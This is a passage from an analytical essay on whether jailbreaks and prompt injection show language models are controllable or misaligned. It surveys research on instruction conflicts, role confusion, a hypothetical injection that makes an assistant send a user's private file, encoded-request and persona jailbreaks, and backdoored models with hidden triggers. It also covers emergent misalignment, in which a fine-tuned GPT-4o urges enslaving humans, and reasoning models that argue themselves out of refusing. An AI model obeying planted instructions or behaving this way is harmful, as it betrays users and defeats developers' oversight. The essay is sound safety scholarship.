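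In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) studied how eight models handled conflicting instructions. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for some the channel made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and the researchers could tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%.

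This supports Belrose's argument that access to a network's internals gives developers a kind of control that they lack over people. The support is limited so far, because the intervention was tested on only one model and four conflicts over format and style, and the model still failed to follow the system message almost half the time.

### Winning by position

A system message differs from a user's message in at least three ways. It comes first, it carries a marker of its role, and it usually reads like a policy. When a model obeys or ignores it, any of these could be the reason. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the three in *Position, Role or Label?* by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model. They tested 14 models with published weights, most of them with "thinking" both off and on, for a total of 26 set-ups, and scored nearly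 1.9 million replies.

The position of conflicting instructions strongly affected which one the models followed. When two conflicting lines shared one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the researchers moved the same lines into separate messages, the first line's share fell by 20 to 61 percentage points, and the later message won in 16 of the 26 set-ups. In every model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, a policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines. In the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to respect the ranking, the policy won most of the conflicts in which it had any effect.

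In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, a policy in the real system or developer message prevailed less often than the same text sent first as a labelled user message imitating that role. The gap appeared in all 26 set-ups and ranged from 6 to 49 points.

This gives mixed support to Pope's second premise. "The latest wins" describes the Qwen 3 models fairly well when the two lines are in separate messages, where the later line won 69% to 89% of the time. But when both lines were in one message, the earlier one usually won.

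The results also complicate the idea that whoever wrote the winning instruction was in control. If the second message wins regardless of who wrote it, its author did influence the model, in the sense that a different second message would have produced a different answer. But the author won because of the message's position, and might lose if the application arranged its text differently. A business that understands these effects can exploit them, while one that doesn't may write a careful policy, see the model obey it in a few trials, and never find out that it did so because of the order of the messages.

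The models rarely warn that instructions conflict. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict mentioned it or hedged. So the party whose instruction the model didn't follow usually gets a confident answer to someone else's instruction.

### Instructions from a stranger

In one trial, Laddha and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B five conflicting instructions about how to write the names of data fields. Two came from the system message, and one each from the user, a saved note and a file that the model had opened with a tool. The model followed the file, which had the least authority. This is harmless when only capitalization is at stake, but it may not be with other instructions.

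Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their files to summarise a web page. The page's author has hidden a request in it for any AI model that reads it to send a copy of a private document. The assistant sends the document and then writes the summary. This is called a prompt injection. The developer trained the assistant not to do this, and the user did not ask it to send the document and may not know that it did.

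The slogan "models do what users tell them" is wrong in this case. The web page's author controlled the more important of the two things the assistant did, despite the model's training not to obey web pages. The user controlled only the less important one, the summary, which arrived as requested.

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation. A model receives a whole conversation as one stream of text, with special markers showing whether each passage comes from the system message, the user, a tool or the model itself. The ranking depends on the model keeping track of these markers. To test whether it does, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each role's markers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell which role a passage had. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the markers' effect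 on that activity.

They then put real user messages under the markers for tool output. Across four models, the probe gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. If the models had relied on the markers, the probe should have classified nearly all of the text as coming from a tool. The models seemed to infer who was speaking largely from how the text sounded. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. Because of it, a stranger's text can gain a user's authority if it sounds like something a user would write.

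The probe also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 simulated attempts to make an agent send out a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the planted command as least like a user's message, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored the command as most like one. The researchers could take this reading before the model began its reply.

Role confusion also weakens the developer's position. The further down a passage is in a system message, the less strongly the probe identifies it as part of that message, and adding extra markers did not change this. This may be related to the finding by Laddha and colleagues that models usually follow the first of two conflicting lines in a system message, though the two effects could have separate causes.

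The probe experiments covered only four models of moderate size, and larger ones may keep better track. Some models already resist most planted instructions in tests, but Ye and colleagues suspect that they do so by recognising familiar attacks, and that this defence has a drawback. A model that cannot tell its user from a web page can protect private files only by treating every request to send one as suspect, including the user's own. Control would then pass from people to the model's judgement about what to allow, even though the safeguard is meant to keep the user in charge.

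### Can an optimist call this controllability?

Pope could reply that the page's author is a person who steered the model with text. This stranger controlled the assistant in the same sense that Walker controlled ChatGPT.

The optimist can improve on this. If Ye and colleagues are right, the assistant was trying to obey its user and mistook someone else for the user. Similarly, a soldier who acts on a forged order is not a mutineer, and the army's remedy is to make orders harder to forge. Prompt injection would then be a problem of telling speakers apart, which is awkward but doesn't suggest that the model has aims of its own. This seems right, and it counts against treating injections as early signs of an AI revolt.

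Some of the text an assistant reads was never an order to it. A manual may contain an example command, and a configuration file may hold a rule that someone wrote years ago for a different program. If the assistant acts on such a line, nobody is using that text to steer it, so it is wrong to claim that somebody is always in control. Saved notes create a stranger case, because a user's preference from last month can override what the same user asks for today.

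The author could also be another AI. In the thread where Marks and Noosphere89 disagreed, a commenter listed two ways an AI might do the jailbreaking itself. It might fool the reward model that scores its answers, or it might act as an agent in society and jailbreak other models in pursuit of a goal. The commenter said in 2023 that this was not yet happening. In either case, the first part of Noosphere89's reply, that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, would no longer be true.

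For users, the question is whether they control what their own assistant does with their files when a stranger writes a paragraph of conflicting instructions. McCauley and colleagues found an average of 69.6% for users against tools, which is not reassuring, although the best models do much better and later ones may improve on them. An optimist can reasonably predict that improvement, but the fact that a human wrote the paragraph does not support the prediction. Banning the account, one of the usual remedies for misuse, would not help much either, because the account belongs to the victim.

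## A refusal that fails when the request is reworded: did the model learn the value?

Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused to say what tools a person would need to cut down a stop sign. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) rewrote the question in an encoding that computers use to send files as text, and Claude answered it. Only the form of the question changed, with no false claim of authority or hidden instruction from a web page. Cutting down the sign would be equally dangerous however the question was written.

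Some critics of Pope and Belrose think a failure like this shows more than a developer's weak control. They argue that if Claude had learned not to help people cause harm, the encoding would have made no difference, so it must have learned something else.

### From a failed refusal to a missing value

A post from February 2026 on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, makes this case at length. Its title gives the conclusion: *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. "Inner misalignment" means that the developer rewarded the right behaviour, but the model learned something that only coincides with it in training. The author leaves out borderline requests and considers flagrant ones, such as a request for help hacking a hospital. The argument then runs as follows:

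1. "Don't help people do serious harm" is a simple rule.
2. The rule is common in the text that models learn from, and developers reinforce it heavily afterwards.
3. Nobody rewarded the model for harmful answers, so the training signal pointed the right way.
4. Companies have strong commercial and legal reasons to stop jailbreaks, and have been trying for years.
5. The model can tell that the request is harmful, apparently even while it is complying.
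6. The refusal still fails when someone changes the language, the tense or the file format, which would not fool a person who understood the rule.
7. So the model learned narrow cues that matched the rule on the training examples, and did not learn the rule.

The author is arguing against "alignment by default", the hope that capable models will pick up human values more or less on their own because human writing is full of them. The author names Pope and Belrose among its supporters. If the hope were sound, this rule should be one of the easiest for a model to learn.

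Steps 1 to 4 are fairly safe to accept for flagrant requests. Step 6 was truer of products in 2023 than of today's best-defended ones, two of which withstood FAR.AI's tests. Most of the dispute is about steps 5 and 7.

Readers can also take more from step 7 than it establishes. "Inner misalignment" usually brings to mind a model with a different goal of its own, but a failed refusal isn't evidence of one. The step supports only the more modest claim that whatever produced the refusal covered fewer requests than the developer intended.

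### A gap in robustness

The obvious reply is that this is a failure of robustness and involves no wrong goal. Image-recognition systems have a similar weakness, since a change too slight for people to see can make them completely mislabel a picture. Engineers call such systems brittle and don't attribute another goal to them. The LessWrong post rejects this reply in a footnote, arguing that a merely brittle model would not seem to know the rule while breaking it.

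Wei and colleagues had already proposed two explanations for why refusals fail, neither of which requires the model to have a hidden goal. One is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the first two. The researchers tested this by changing the wording to remove the conflict, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

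The other is "mismatched generalisation", which fits the stop sign example. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. Claude had probably learned to read the encoding from many examples in pretraining, while the examples of refusals were probably in ordinary language.

The researchers built attacks on these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety testing and another 317 that GPT-4 had written and that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests from the companies' testing and on over 96% of the requests overall. All three models are long obsolete, so these percentages don't describe current models. The researchers' warning about scale is still relevant. A larger model learns to read more kinds of text, and refusal training may not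 cover each new kind.

Mismatched generalisation explains the failure but doesn't fully excuse it. Claude answered instead of refusing, so it must have understood the question in its new encoding. Step 7 is partly right, because if refusing had depended on what the question meant, understanding it should have been enough to trigger a refusal.

### A few words deep

What had refusal training taught, if not the rule? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that much of it concerned how to begin an answer. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model writes by choosing one token after another. The researchers took harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and compared, at each position, the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model and of its untrained base model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

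D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where p(w) is the trained model's probability for the next token w, q(w) is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero where the two models agree. In both families they tested, Llama 2 and Gemma, D was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one would have.

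The researchers also tested base models, which had received no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with a short apology and the words "I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the figure dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model acquired any values from this. Both had learned in pretraining that a sentence that opens with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions for a burglary.

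A safety-trained model can therefore do well on a test by learning little more than how to begin a refusal. Qi and colleagues think the usual training methods encourage this. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. When a model learns from rewards on its own answers, it soon begins nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so it almost never gets to practise recovering from a harmful opening. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

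This finding supports both sides. A rule against causing harm should apply to the fortieth word as much as to the first, so the LessWrong post is right that these models had not fully learned it. But this happened because training gave them little reason to learn more, which is a much more ordinary explanation than a rival goal.

### A different character answers

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the post treats a language model as a single agent. In the commenter's view, the network can produce many characters, and a jailbreak like DAN makes it switch to a different one. The helpful assistant keeps its values but is no longer the character answering. Alignment would then be a property of individual characters rather than of the whole network.

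*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this account. The researchers studied three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while the researchers recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. They averaged the activity across the roles and subtracted that average from the default assistant's activity. The result is a direction, the "Assistant Axis", along which they could measure how assistant-like the model was at any moment. Evaluators and consultants were near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts were far from it.

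Pushing the model's activity along this axis changed the character it played. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When its activity was pushed away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

The researchers then tried 1,100 jailbreaks that told the models to adopt a character likely to comply. These produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked without the character. Pushing the models' internal activity back towards the assistant reduced the harmful answers considerably. The models usually still engaged with the question but redirected it in a harmless direction.

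Lu and colleagues turned this into a safeguard that they call activation capping. At selected layers it applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activity, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis, and τ is a minimum that the researchers chose from the usual range. If the position is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

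The researchers intervened on the network in these experiments, so the results show more than a correlation. They also show some limits of the persona account. About 40% of the harmful answers remained with the cap in place. Distance from the assistant predicted harm only moderately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, and the kind of character mattered too. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The three models were not the leading ones of their time, and none reasoned at length before answering.

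The LessWrong author accepted that personas are closer to agents than networks are, but replied that people need the whole system to be safe. The author takes alignment by default to predict that developers can easily train a well-behaved character and that they can easily make it dominate. Jailbreaks are strong evidence against the second prediction, but the author considers them weak evidence against the first because some work without changing the character.

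This seems a good answer, because a pharmacist's honesty would do little for a hospital's patients if any visitor could bring in a replacement. The measurements also suggest that the models leave the assistant persona easily even when nobody is attacking it. In simulated conversations with no jailbreak, all three drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Coding questions kept them close to it. In one exchange, Qwen was playing a broker of insider information until a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back into the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in about half of the repeated runs.

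The persona account has less to offer on the stop sign. An encoded question doesn't invite Claude to be anyone else.

### A good person can be fooled

Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued that someone can be tricked into a terrible act without having bad values. The commenter's example was Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy destroys an inhabited planet in what he believes is a simulation. Some jailbreaks rely on a false story, and the attackers who ran an espionage campaign through Claude in 2025 used one. If the story were true, helping might be the right thing to do, so on this view the assistant is gullible but its morals are intact.

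The commenter who had defended the persona account went further, arguing that a story that appeals to moral reasons can only work on a system that responds to them, so the success of such jailbreaks is evidence that the model has absorbed some morality. A third participant doubted that most jailbreaks work this way, and mentioned that strings of gibberish, which tell no story, also get past refusals. Neither had figures on how common each kind is, but the defender of the persona account suggested that collections of real jailbreaks could settle the question.

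Millière, in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, rejects the idea that the models are merely fooled. Developers generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. If a student preparing for a debating contest asks a chatbot to argue for a hateful position without hedging, helpfulness favours writing the speech but harmlessness favours refusing. The conflict exists even if the student is telling the truth, so a false belief can't be its cause.

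Millière uses moral philosophy's distinction between a "prima facie" obligation, which counts in favour of an act but which something weightier can override, and what a person ought to do all things considered. People can deliberate about their prima facie obligations to work out what they ought to do. In Millière's view, current training only strengthens separate dispositions to help and to refuse, and the wording of a prompt determines which one the model acts on. Millière adds that training models to reason before answering has not solved the problem.

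Millière also argues that gullibility can't explain why absurd stories work, because models readily identify the same stories as implausible when asked. This argument is weaker than the debating example, since many people would recognise a scam if a friend described it and still fall for it on the telephone. But the debating example is a request that some decent people would grant. When a flagrant request comes with a false justification, it remains possible that the model was fooled, and researchers can check this by examining the network's internal activity as it processes the story.

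### What the network registers

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for one signal for harmfulness and another for refusal. To find the harmfulness signal, they averaged the network's activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then took the difference. This difference is a direction, and a new request's position along it indicates how strongly the network represents the request as harmful. They found a second direction for refusal in a similar way.

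At the last token of the user's request, the model's internal activity grouped requests by whether they were harmful, including harmful ones that the model went on to accept. A few tokens later, at the markers that close the user's turn, it grouped them by whether the model was about to refuse. The directions for harmfulness and refusal had little in common. In slides on the work, Zhao and colleagues put their cosine similarity at around 0.1 for Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

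Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the network's activity could make the model refuse a harmless request. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes. For a harmless request, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally didn't. So the harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly made it produce the language of refusal.

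Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. A detector built on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks against the Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to spot unsafe text. This is the best support so far for step 5 of the argument. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* similarly reports that simple classifiers could use the network's activity to identify harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model had written anything, even where it went on to comply.

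However, a model can recognise harm without caring about it. When researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. The signal can therefore show whether a reworded request fooled the model, but not that the model cares about harm.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) supports the opposite answer to that question. In its examples, jailbreaks substantially reduced the harmfulness signal by the end of the request, as they would if the model had mistaken a harmful request for a harmless one. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They measured both signals for three kinds of successful jailbreak, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with separate measurements while the model read the request and while it answered.

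| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Harm signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a different persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewrites the request | Low | High | High |
| Disguises the request as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Each of the three replies to the LessWrong argument seems to match a different row. In the persona row, the network represents the request as harmful from the start but the refusal signal stays low, which is consistent with a change of character. In the rewriting row, the network represents the request as harmless, as it would if the model were deceived. In the code row, it represents the request as almost entirely benign, as mismatched generalisation would predict.

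The stop sign example is closest to the last row, as are many of the simple tricks that the LessWrong post lists, such as changing the file format. These tricks are the strongest evidence for step 6, because no person who understood the rule would fall for them, but the weakest for step 5. If the code disguise is representative, the network did not detect the harm when it read the request, so it was not knowingly breaking a rule. Only the persona jailbreaks look like knowing violations, and they change more than the form of the request.

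The last column gives the author a fallback argument. While answering, the network detected at least part of what it had missed when reading the request, but it carried on. We would expect a person tricked into reading out a dangerous recipe to stop on realising what it was. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that recognition of harm grew as a harmful answer got longer. However, the signal was clear only when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and it was much weaker in the words of the answer itself. So the network contained the information, but in a form that may have had little effect on what the model wrote next. That fits what Qi and colleagues found, since training had rarely required a model to stop halfway.

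These readings are tentative because nobody has published such measurements for Claude v1.3, the main models in the table are small, and each row rests on one example of its kind. In the second row, the model complied even though the refusal signal was high, so its decision must depend on something else as well.

On this evidence, the models had learned to recognise harm and to refuse, but did not reliably connect the two. The LessWrong post is right that this falls short of learning the value, but it has not shown that the models had any other goal.

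### Can training close the gap?

If the connection is the weak point, strengthening it should make jailbreaks less successful. Chua and colleagues retrained their two main models so that harmful requests would activate both directions together, both while the model read the request and while it answered. The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell by a factor of 4.67 in the Llama model and 4.75 in the Qwen model. The models kept their general ability and did not start refusing more harmless requests.

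Training can also affect later parts of an answer. Qi and colleagues made models more resistant by training them on examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard one by measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one.

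So shallow refusals are not inevitable in language models, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of jailbreaks, that a model can't learn such a rule at all. But this doesn't support the idea of alignment by default, because in each case researchers found a specific defect and designed training to repair it. Similarly, according to a footnote in the LessWrong post, solving jailbreaks after years of trial and error would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy.

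Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, doubt that repairs made after pretraining will ever be enough. They describe values added at that stage as a coating that is easy to get around because the model's abilities formed without it. They want developers to rewrite the pretraining text so that the model learns values along with knowledge from the start, for instance by presenting a book as something a single, consistent narrator is reading and reflecting on. They do not test this proposal, and they acknowledge that such a model might not easily take on new roles or very different objectives. That would make it harder for both users and the developer to redirect.

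### Does a theorem make jailbreaks inevitable?

One commenter on the LessWrong post claimed that mathematics had already settled the matter. The commenter said that *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) had proved that if a model has any chance of some behaviour, a suitable prompt can raise that chance as close to 100% as anyone likes. The commenter later reread the paper and withdrew the claim. Another participant dismissed the proof as showing only that a model can repeat something it has said before, which is also incorrect.

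The theorem concerns an average score. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then write the model's probability distribution over text as a blend of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed a prompt. The proof needs three conditions:

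- α is greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved part has an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. Each new sentence that comes from the ill-behaved part must, on average, favour that part over the other by more than a fixed amount β, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

Under these conditions, for any positive number ε, however small, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The prompt need be no longer than

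(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The limit is therefore set by γ, the level of the ill-behaved part. Suppose that part is rude (−1) in 65% of its sentences and polite (+1) in the other 35%, so that its average is −0.3. The theorem then guarantees a prompt that brings the model down to about −0.3. It does not guarantee that the model will certainly be rude, or that it will produce any particular insult.

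The proof works because a prompt acts as evidence about which part the text comes from. By the ordinary rule for updating odds,

new odds of P₋ = old odds × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

A prompt that is much more typical of the ill-behaved part makes that part dominate what follows. In the simplest case, the ill-behaved part always gives a certain response and the well-behaved part never does. If the response starts with a probability of 0.0001, its odds are also about 0.0001. A prompt that multiplies those odds by 100,000 raises them to about 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%. A prompt that multiplies them by only 1,000 raises the probability to about 9%.

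For two behaviours in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives between one and seven sentences. The estimates are rough because nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the researchers used specially trained models as stand-ins.

The theorem shows less about values than its admirers in the thread supposed. It assumes that the model contains an ill-behaved part, so it can't be evidence that a given model has one. If training removed the behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The theorem also doesn't establish how hard it would be for a real attacker to find the prompt. The participant who had dismissed the proof made a better point about this difficulty when they noted that the right key opens any encrypted file, and encryption is secure because finding that key takes too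 much computation.

One commenter hoped that the theorem might not apply to a model if its network's activity were capped, as Lu and colleagues did. It might not, if the cap removed the ill-behaved part of the model or made it indistinguishable from the rest. But a capped model still assigns probabilities to text, so the theorem would apply if the model met the same three conditions.

The formula gives developers a reason not to rely on making bad behaviour rare. If training made the ill-behaved part a thousand times less likely, log 1/α would rise by about 7, and with β at 5 the maximum prompt length would grow by less than a sentence and a half. Training may also raise β, which shortens the prompt. Wolf and colleagues found β about five times higher in a model trained on human feedback than in its base model. They only conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier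 to trigger.

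## Models that misbehave without being jailbroken

If a person is controlling a jailbroken model, an uncontrolled model should differ by doing harmful things that nobody asked for. Researchers have made such models on purpose, and companies have released or tested a few by accident. Pope and Belrose's argument depends on this difference, because without it, calling a jailbreak "control" would tell us very little.

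### Two ways to retrain GPT-4o

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Emergent Misalignment*, later published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. They trained one copy on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user, and another on a dataset in which about 2% of the examples showed the assistant helping with a harmful request. They called the second copy "jailbroken", though they had changed its weights and not just its input.

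The researchers asked the models harmless, open-ended questions. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The copy wrote that AI should enslave humans. It recommended fraud or violence to someone who wanted money fast, and it often named Hitler or Stalin when asked about inspiring historical figures. When a user mentioned being bored, it made dangerous suggestions without any warning.

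The insecure-code copy refused harmful requests much more often than the jailbroken copy did. But it did worse on the open questions, on a test of deception, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A safety test that counted only refusals would have rated the insecure-code copy as safer, even though it recommended enslaving humanity.

This is good evidence for the optimists. A model can lose its refusals without becoming generally malicious, so the jailbroken copy might help a burglar who asks but would seldom suggest burglary to someone who is bored. It still did worse than the insecure-code copy on harmful requests, and though it did better elsewhere, the insecure-code copy is a poor standard for good behavior. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that some models altered to comply with harmful requests denied being more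 likely to comply than an ordinary assistant.

### Nobody asked for the malice

Two further copies helped to isolate the cause. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the researchers rewrote the users' messages to ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. Neither copy showed misalignment, so the security holes alone were not enough to cause it. The misalignment seems to have come from training on answers that let an unsuspecting user down. This would fit the persona account if the model had learned to play someone who does that.

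The answers about enslavement fail the controllability argument's own test. The user had asked for some thoughts about humans and AI, and the researchers had trained the model to write bad code. Both had influenced the model, but neither had asked for these answers. Before publishing, the researchers asked people who work on AI safety to rate how surprising various outcomes would be, and the respondents rated the real ones highly surprising.

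Pope counts training among the most powerful ways to control an AI. In this experiment, training produced the narrow behaviour the trainers wanted, but also a broad change they had not foreseen. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. Its answers were strongly misaligned when the trigger was present and almost always fine otherwise. A developer who did not know the trigger could test such a model for a long time and find nothing wrong.

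### Malicious or only unfiltered?

The contrast with jailbreaking would disappear if training on insecure code had only removed the model's restraints. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* repeats the training and argues that this is what happened. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the team's copy said it would make kindness mandatory and set up "empathy centers". It also imitated a drunk person convincingly. The team had GPT-4o judge whether a human had written 100 responses from their copy and 100 from the original model, and the copy sounded far more human. They concluded that fine-tuning had damaged the effects of OpenAI's post-training and pushed the model back towards one that simply continues text.

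The original researchers' side replied that the team had compared the wrong models. Fine-tuning on secure code also made GPT-4o less coherent but did not make it misaligned, so the useful comparison was between the insecure-code copy and the secure-code copy. The replicators agreed that this comparison was worth making. The refusals are also a difficulty for the replicators' theory. If the insecure-code copy had lost its filter, it should have accepted harmful requests as readily as the jailbroken copy, but it refused far more of them.

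Some evidence does favour the replicators. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) cite a finding from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the internal activity behind misaligned answers has nearly the same direction as the base model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. They interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model already has. Their own results fit this explanation, as the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most. But an eroded model could still give malicious answers to people who had not asked for any, so its behaviour would differ from a jailbreak whether or not this explanation is right.

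### How common is it?

The effect looks less general in Schreiber and Goldstein's larger study than in the headline figure of 20%. That figure came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein instead gave models 240 unfinished sentences to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1's completion described ending the friendship after the model was trained on secure code, but hunting the person down with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. The researchers counted a model as affected only if it scored significantly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. They trained each open model twice to check whether the result recurred.

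The effect recurred in only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and also appeared in GPT-4o. Both of those open models have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all 13 models the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. The sample is small, and the largest models account for most of that correlation. Still, the ten models that showed no consistent effect offer little reassurance to developers of large models.

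More encouragingly, stopping training early avoided the misalignment in five of the seven runs where it otherwise occurred, with at least 90% of the task learned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions deteriorated. Users can't inspect GPT-4o's intermediate versions, but slowing its training removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

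Early stopping worked less well when the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned on the 240 sentences, on average before they had learned 40% of the task, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the learning. The sentences concern harm and safety, as medical advice does, so some of the measured misalignment may directly reflect what the models were trained to say.

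Pope and Belrose can fairly claim the coding result as a success for control by training. But someone had to suspect a problem in answers unrelated to code and keep measuring those answers during training.

### Models that argue themselves out of refusing

Noosphere89 defended the controllability argument on the grounds that a human has to carry out the jailbreak. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes models that carry out much of the jailbreak themselves. These are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Other teams had made them by taking models that reliably refused harmful requests and training them, without any harmful examples, to reason better about mathematics, code or science.

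Yong and Bach gave such models 313 harmful requests in plain words. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of them before the reasoning training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards, depending on the model. When asked to plan the theft of customers' credit card details from a shop, one model produced reasoning that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user had not said so. Other models' reasoning treated a question as hypothetical or as meant for a story.

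The researchers counted these cases by having GPT-5 look for sentences in which a model argued itself out of refusing, and checked GPT-5's judgements against 250 examples they had labelled by hand. Such sentences preceded 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. The rest must have had another cause, perhaps just a greater readiness to comply.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning already included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models correctly classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

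Yong and Bach then studied the internal activity of one model, s1.1-7B, using directions for compliance and perceived harm much like those of Zhao and colleagues. In 102 examples they had marked by hand, they measured this activity before and after the self-jailbreaking sentence. They also had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer excused the request, and measured again.

| Sentence in the model's reasoning | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
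|---|---|---|
| Excuses the request | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten so that it does not | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was the same in both conditions, so the excuse seems to have caused the change. Persuasive users get a similar effect by inventing a good reason for a bad request, but here the model invented the reason and then acted as if it were true. When the researchers pushed the network's activity back towards perceiving harm, the model refused more often.

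Noosphere89's claim is therefore false for these models if "jailbreak" means the work of getting past a refusal. The broader claim that somebody is steering fits these models better, since the user asked for a plan to steal card details and got one. With effort E close to zero, the user's probability of getting a forbidden answer, p(E), rose from under 0.05 to at least 0.60. The teams that ran the reasoning training had lost most of their control over such answers, though nobody had tried to take it from them.

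Yong and Bach largely fixed the problem by adding only 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the 1,000 used to train s1.1-7B. The new version refused over 95% of harmful requests without getting worse at mathematics or science. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse, but it refused anyway. The models in the study had open weights and no more than 32 billion parameters, so the failure may be due more to teams leaving out safety training than to a general problem with reasoning models.

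Models can also jailbreak other models, as Yong and Bach note, so the attacker need not be a person at all.

### Bing's hostile chats
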